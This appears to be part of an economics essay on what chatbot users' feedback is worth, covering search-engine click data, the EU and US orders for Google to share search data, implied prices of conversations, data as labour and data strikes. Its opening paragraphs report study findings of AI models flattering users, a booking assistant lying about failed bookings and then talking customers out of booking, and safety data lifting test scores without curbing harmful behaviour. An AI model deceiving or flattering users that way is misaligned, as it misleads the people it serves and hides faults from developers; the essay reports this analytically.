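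If 1% of a million conversations led to a reported outcome, the company would have 10,000 reports, and the standard error of the measured success rate would be at most half a percentage point. That is enough to compare two versions of a model, but it leaves 99% of the conversations without a label. People who report outcomes may also differ from other users.

Expert review helps with answers that users can't check, and OpenAI's testers noticed something that the A/B test didn't detect. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will score it, so it can't tailor its flattery to her as it can to a user with a long chat history. But reviewers, like the contractors on Project Lily, don't know what happened afterwards.

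Automatic reviewers are cheaper, but they worked only partly in that study. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk customers out of booking instead. Adding ordinary safety data barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy-like chats, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. The safety data did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which could have reassured a developer who looked only at those.

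A company can also limit how hard it trains on a signal, which reduces the damage from a bad signal but doesn't make the signal more accurate. Meta did this after version 12 by treating very high reward-model scores as a warning. In the example with two reward signals, keeping the thumbs signal at 20% would have kept the honest answer ahead. The safe share would differ between topics, though, because flattery probably earns a larger bonus in a chat about a break-up than in one about tax.

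Training a model simply to resist users would lose much of the value of their feedback. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that such training can stop a model from changing its mind when it should. Anthropic found a related side effect in Sonnet 5, whose discouraging or moralising "wet blanket" replies became slightly more common as its sycophancy fell. Suppose users are right in 60 of every 100 disputes. A model that always gives way would end up with 60 correct answers, and one that never does would end up with 40. To do better than both, a model has to respond to the reasons users give, but a thumbs-up does not record whether they gave any.

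## What user interactions are worth in money, and to whom

Feedback that sometimes misleads a model can still be worth money to the company that collects it. The company hopes that users' data will improve its product and attract more users. A user who wants a share of the proceeds has less bargaining power, because her leaving would hardly affect the company.

### Users who attract more users

A company with more users collects more feedback, which improves its product and attracts more users. Investors often call this loop a data flywheel. Suppose an advert brings in 100 new users, and what the company learns from them improves the product enough to attract another 20. If those 20 lead to 4 more, and so on, the company gains 100 / (1 − 0.2) = 125 users. If each group were 90% as large as the one before, the total would be 1,000. At 100% or more, growth would continue until something else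 stopped it, and one company would probably end up with most of the market.

For this to happen, the company has to keep learning from users even after it has a lot of data. Users have to notice the improvement and be willing to switch because of it. Competitors must also lack a cheaper way to make the same improvement, such as hiring experts.

Users also bring in revenue, which pays for computing power and researchers. If a company's models improve as it gains users, the revenue may therefore have contributed more than the conversations, and outsiders would have trouble telling which mattered more.

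### Clicks on search results

The best evidence on the feedback loop comes from web search, because search engines have learned from clicks for more than twenty years. If most people who search for a phrase skip the first result and click the third, the engine can move the third one up.

Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, reports Aurélien Mähl's case for a strong loop. Mähl works for DuckDuckGo, a small search engine that wants access to Google's data. He concedes that any engine can find Facebook for someone who types "Facebook", and says that the gap lies in unusual and complicated searches. Evidence in the US antitrust case against Google covered 3.7 million different phrases that people searched for on Google or Bing in one week. Google alone received 93% of them and Bing alone received 4%, leaving about 3% that both received. Each phrase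 counts once, however many people typed it, so the two engines overlap much more in the most common searches.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*, worked with a small search engine and found that its results were about as good as Google's when it had enough data, but worse for less popular searches. Old data seems to matter less. Chiou and Tucker, in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, found little evidence that search results got worse when engines kept their logs for a shorter time.

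To estimate what more clicks would add, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Bing's internal logs. They took queries that were new to Bing and estimated how the click-through rate, the share of searches that lead to a click, rose as Bing collected more data. The relationship was logarithmic:

click-through rate = a + b log(number of queries)

Under this formula, each doubling of the data adds the same number of points. Allcott and colleagues predict that Google's data would raise Bing's rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, or 13 more clicks per thousand searches. The US court found that Google collects in 13 months what Bing would need 17.5 years to gather, so Google collects data about 16 times as fast. Adding Google's data to its own would give Bing about 17 times as much, or roughly four doublings, so each doubling would add about 0.3 points.

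The researchers call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it depends on strong assumptions. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of quality, since someone may click on a useless page or find the answer in the list of results without clicking. And the average could hide larger gains on the rare searches that worry DuckDuckGo.

Bing is also already large. An engine with a thousandth of Google's data would gain about ten doublings, or 3 points, from access to that data if the same curve held for engines that small. Shared data should therefore help small engines and newcomers most.

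### Quality and market share

The other half of the loop, in which better results attract more users, looks weak too. Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 people who searched on desktop computers and paid some of them to use Bing. For one group, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. People noticed the results were worse, but Bing's share in that group fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 9 points.

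Habit mattered more. The researchers offered Google users $10 to make Bing their default search engine for two days, and 81% accepted. Two months later, 46% of those who had switched were still using Bing. Asked why they had stayed, 38% of this group said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy.

The researchers then used these results to simulate changes to the market. If everyone paid attention, could switch at no cost and knew how good each engine was, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%. Giving Bing Google's click data would hardly change its share, because the data would improve Bing's search results only slightly and few people would switch in response. Three of the researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, and one has consulted for Google in litigation.

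In this market, being the default seems to explain more of the leader's position than having more data does. A chatbot company may gain more users by paying to be the default assistant on a phone than by learning from the users it already has.

### Orders to share search data

Courts and regulators have nevertheless treated Google's data as valuable enough to force Google to share it. In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ordered remedies in September 2025 that include sharing some search data with qualified competitors. Both sides have appealed and jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The government wants the appeals court to uphold the finding that Google monopolised search, and also to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds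 Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google argues that "competition on the merits" never breaks antitrust law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). It also accuses the government of demanding measures that go beyond the existing order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

The European Union has specified in more detail what Google must share and at what price. Google had offered European search data since March 2024, but hardly anyone took it. In *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, Rijo (2026) reports that the dataset included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months, and that the data was on average four and a half months old on delivery. The full file had about 30 billion rows a quarter. But according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification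 proceedings*, the filter removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. Google also excluded AI chatbots and limited access to three years, so the missing queries may not be the only reason so few took the data.

On 16 July 2026, the Commission ordered Google to offer much more, including what people searched for, which results they saw and how they interacted with them. The delay before Google shares the data may be as short as seven days. Each user in the data must belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Google must also leave out queries with rare terms, such as full names and passwords, so rivals will miss some unusual searches.

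Companies whose AI chatbots offer search can apply too. To qualify, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service in the EU, and either two years of operation there or, if it is newer, more than €50 million in investment. A chatbot company may use the data to find better web pages for its answers, but may not train general-purpose AI models on it. The order therefore treats clicks as valuable for search but does not test what they would add to a language model.

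Google wanted a price based on the data's value, but the Commission rejected this. Rivals will pay the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a limited return on the money Google invests in doing so. Suppose sharing costs Google €10 million a year and five companies split the bill equally. Each company pays about €2 million plus the return, even if the data adds €50 million to that company's profits. The price will therefore depend on Google's costs and indicate very little about what the data is worth. None of the money will go to the people whose searches produced the data.

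*Google Details Who Can License Its Search Data In Europe* (Southern, 2026) describes the eligibility rules and sample data that Google published around the start of September. Google appealed the data-sharing order on 29 September, according to *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (Euronews, 2026). *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (The News International, 2026) adds that Google asked the EU court to suspend the order, which could open the data to OpenAI. In *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (AP, 2026), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, says the order would expose private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation. Mähl worries instead that Google could overcharge for data that is less useful than it should be, because rivals must pass yearly independent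 audits but no outside auditor will check the costs and filters that Google reports. Unless the court intervenes, sharing starts in January 2027.

### How chatbots differ from search engines

A search engine can learn about a phrase directly from the clicks of people who typed it before. Chatbot requests are longer, and two people rarely write the same one, so the company has to train a model that applies what it learns from one conversation to others. In one way this makes a large user base more valuable, because almost every request is rare. But pretraining lets a model answer requests that nobody has made before, whereas a search engine with no clicks on a phrase lacks one of its main clues.

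Chatbots also have substitutes for user feedback that search engines lacked for most of their history, such as automatic checks and experts' marking schemes.

Serving users also takes scarce computing power. In Stratechery's September 2026 interview, Greg Brockman says OpenAI is so short of it that it has to choose its projects carefully, and that it cancelled Sora, its video product, because other work took priority. The interviewer had suggested that ChatGPT's popularity used up processors OpenAI needed elsewhere. If so, serving a free user who asks for recipes could hold back the next model more than her feedback helps it.

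### OpenAI's users and Anthropic's model

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, by its own count. On 17 November, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, second on an index of model ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If having more users reliably led to a better model, OpenAI's model should have ranked first.

Anthropic usually reports business customers instead of weekly users, so its figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's. In September 2025, Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users. A business customer can be one programmer or a bank with thousands of staff, and the count leaves out people with personal accounts.

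Suppose, for illustration, that Claude has 100 million weekly users. OpenAI would have twelve times as many, a lead of about 3.6 doublings. If the returns to chatbot data flattened as they do in Bing's logs, this lead would improve quality only slightly, and better research or more computing power could easily outweigh it.

The two companies' users also do different things. Many people use Claude for programming, where an error message soon shows when an answer doesn't work. A correction from such a user may teach a model more than a thumbs-up on a poem.

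But much professional programming happens in business accounts, whose data AI companies don't train on by default. Anthropic may therefore learn from far fewer people than its total use suggests. If so, its first place would be stronger evidence against the idea that a company needs the most user data. It would also be less likely that Anthropic won because its users give better feedback, since it can't freely train on many of the best examples.

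The ranking favours abilities that developers can train with automatic checks. An index of how well models comfort people or plan family holidays might rank them differently, and ChatGPT's huge audience might help more with those tasks. The order can also change with the next release. The comparison shows that a very large lead in users does not guarantee the most capable model, but it can't show how good OpenAI's model would have been without those users.

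### The price of one conversation

There is no open market in chatbot conversations where anyone can look up a price, but some companies have offered a trade. In 2025, OpenAI gave some API customers up to a million free tokens a day on its larger models if they let it train on their inputs and outputs. One of those models, GPT-4o, normally cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. For a conversation with 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the customer therefore saved:

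- Input: 3,000 × $2.50 / 1,000,000 = 0.75 cents
- Output: 1,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = 1 cent

The implied price is 1.75 cents per conversation. The offer probably cost OpenAI less than this, because OpenAI charged more for tokens than they cost to produce, and some customers would not have bought the tokens they received free. Free tokens also attract developers, so OpenAI may have counted part of the cost as marketing. The price applies only to customers who accepted the offer. A hospital that refused must have thought its data was worth more, or that sharing it was too risky.

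API data may also lack the user reactions that make feedback useful. For example, a program that sends a document for summarising often records no reaction to the summary. A log that contains a clear correction could be worth much more, and model developers in China pay far higher prices for selected records of users' behaviour.

Google makes a similar trade with developers. It may use their content to improve its products if they use the free version of its Gemini API, but it promises not to if they pay. By contrast, people on ChatGPT's free plan can turn off training and keep their access, so the implied price of a conversation is zero. OpenAI gets the data mainly because most people leave the setting alone.

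Allcott and colleagues estimate the price of using a less familiar search engine, which is close to a price for data. In their model, the typical user of Google's Chrome browser would need $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, or 4.6 cents per search at five searches a day. The money compensates her for using an engine she likes less, and Bing also gets her clicks. People differed widely. A payment of $1 raised Bing's share among Google users to 31%, while $25 raised it only to 74%. Paying everyone the same price for their data would probably overpay some people and fail to persuade others.

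A conversation can also earn money without training a model. In Stratechery's March 2025 interview with Sam Altman, the interviewer argued that ChatGPT could target adverts extremely well because people type so much into it. Altman was reluctant, but liked the idea of a 2% fee when someone buys a product they found through Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long investigations. If a user bought a $500 washing machine this way, OpenAI would earn $10, more than 500 times the implied price of a conversation as training data. Brockman thinks OpenAI may also be able to find patients for clinical trials that would otherwise miss them, since about 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. A company could therefore have good reason to value its users very highly even if their feedback didn't improve its models.

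### Everyone's data and one person's

At 1.75 cents each, five conversations a week would come to $4.55 a year per person, or about $5.5 billion for 1.2 billion users. Nobody has offered that much, and the price would surely fall if so many conversations were put up for sale at once. But the total helps illustrate why users have so little bargaining power.

Suppose the data is worth $5.5 billion a year to the company, and that its value grows logarithmically, as quality did in Bing's logs:

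V(N) = k ln(N / 1,000,000)

N is the number of users, and the formula assumes that data from the first million is worth nothing. With 1.2 billion users, k is about $770 million. If one person leaves, the company loses k / N, or 64 cents a year. That is about a seventh of the average of $4.55 per user, because other users' data already contains most of what the model would have learned from that person's.

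A company that negotiates with users one at a time has no reason to pay a user more than that user's marginal contribution, which is what the company would lose if that user alone left. If the company paid every user this amount, it would spend $770 million and keep the other $4.7 billion.

| Users who leave | Annual loss to the company | Loss per person who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One | 64 cents | $0.64 |
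| Half | about $530 million | $0.89 |
| 90% | about $1.8 billion | $1.64 |

Users who withdraw their data together have more effect than a single user who leaves, but less than one might expect. If half the users withdrew their data, the company would lose only a tenth of its value. These figures depend on the assumed curve and on the users being alike. If nearly everyone who asks about a rare disease left, the company could lose most of what it knows about helping patients with that disease.

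Users can also lower the price of one another's data. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows in a theoretical model that when one person's data reveals something about others, each person has less reason to protect their own and will accept less money for it. For example, a user gains little by hiding a dislike of long answers if a million similar users have already complained about long answers.

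### Data as labour

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) propose treating data as people's work, rather than the usual view of it as a by-product of their consumption that belongs to whoever collects it. They argue that if companies paid for data, people would have a reason to produce more of it and take more care over it. They blame the lack of payment partly on the power of large platforms, which can keep pay low as the only employer in a town can.

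This proposal fits the market for expert training data fairly well, since AI companies already pay lawyers and doctors to write examples. It is harder to apply to ordinary chats. Most users would ask for help with a letter anyway, so paying them would cost a lot and produce few extra conversations. Payment could also make the data worse by rewarding fake conversations. At 1.75 cents a conversation, a program that held 10,000 of them a day would earn its owner $175. The company would have to spend money to keep fakes out, and would probably reject some real users by mistake.

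The principle of paying people for their data applies whether or not interactions are worth more than pretraining text. Their relative value affects how the money is divided between chatbot users and the novelists, programmers and Wikipedia editors who wrote the text. If the text contributes more to a model, its writers would get more of the money.

### Bargaining and data strikes

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also suggest that people could form unions to bargain over their data. A union's main threat would be a data strike, in which members stop supplying data but may keep using the product. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated such strikes against film recommendation systems in *"Data Strikes"* and found that strikes could be effective, though organisers would face difficult trade-offs.

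Users could start a strike against a chatbot quickly, since they would only have to change a setting. But the company could keep training on their earlier conversations, simulate users or hire annotators, and users who didn't join the strike would still benefit from a better deal. Strikers' best hope is that old data goes out of date. Meta's reward models, for example, became much less accurate on new conversations within a month or so. Strikers would also be harder to replace if they were all the specialists in a small field than if they were a random tenth of ChatGPT's users.

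Collective bargaining depends more on the marginal value of interactions than data as labour does. But even if interactions add more than raw text, the developer could hire annotators instead, which limits what users can demand. If a $50 million contract with annotators would improve the model as much as a year of users' feedback, a users' union could demand no more than $50 million, however little extra text would add.

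### Payment for each contribution

A company could try to pay users according to how much their conversations improve the model. A programmer who explains a subtle bug would then earn more than someone who says "thanks". This seems fairer than a flat rate and would reward the careful feedback that companies say they want.

It is hard to work out what each conversation contributed. To calculate the Shapley value, the averaging method for sharing credit, the company would need to know how the model performs with every possible combination of contributors, and just 30 contributors make more than a billion combinations. Researchers have developed approximations, but the effect of one conversation on a large model is far smaller than the random variation between two training runs. A company could more realistically measure the contribution of a group. For example, it could train one small model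 with nurses' feedback and another without it, then divide a payment among the nurses based on the difference.

Payment also conflicts with privacy. To pay the programmer months later, the company has to keep a record linking her to the conversation, whereas Anthropic currently separates chats from users' IDs before training. People with the most sensitive conversations might reasonably prefer anonymity to a few cents.

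Paying users according to how much their interactions measurably improve a model could work whether or not those interactions are worth more than pretrained knowledge. If user feedback turned out to add little, the payments would be small.

### Free access as payment

Defenders of the current arrangement can argue that users are already paid in answers, which cost money to produce. The implied price of a conversation's data, 1.75 cents, equals the list price of the answers because users trade one for the other. Many people would consider this a good deal. A student who uses a free chatbot every day probably values it at far more than $4.55 a year.

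This defence fits free accounts much better than paid ones. ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers supply data unless they opt out, and their subscription costs the same either way. If people on the free plan can also opt out without losing access, the free answers are not really a payment for data. OpenAI may offer them to attract future subscribers or to show adverts, which it began testing in ChatGPT in early 2026.

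The defence doesn't depend on whether interactions are worth more than pretraining text. But if they are worth a great deal, it is less convincing as an account of fair pay, because every free user gets much the same access. A retired nurse who corrects a chatbot's advice on wound care receives no more for it than someone who asks for cat names.
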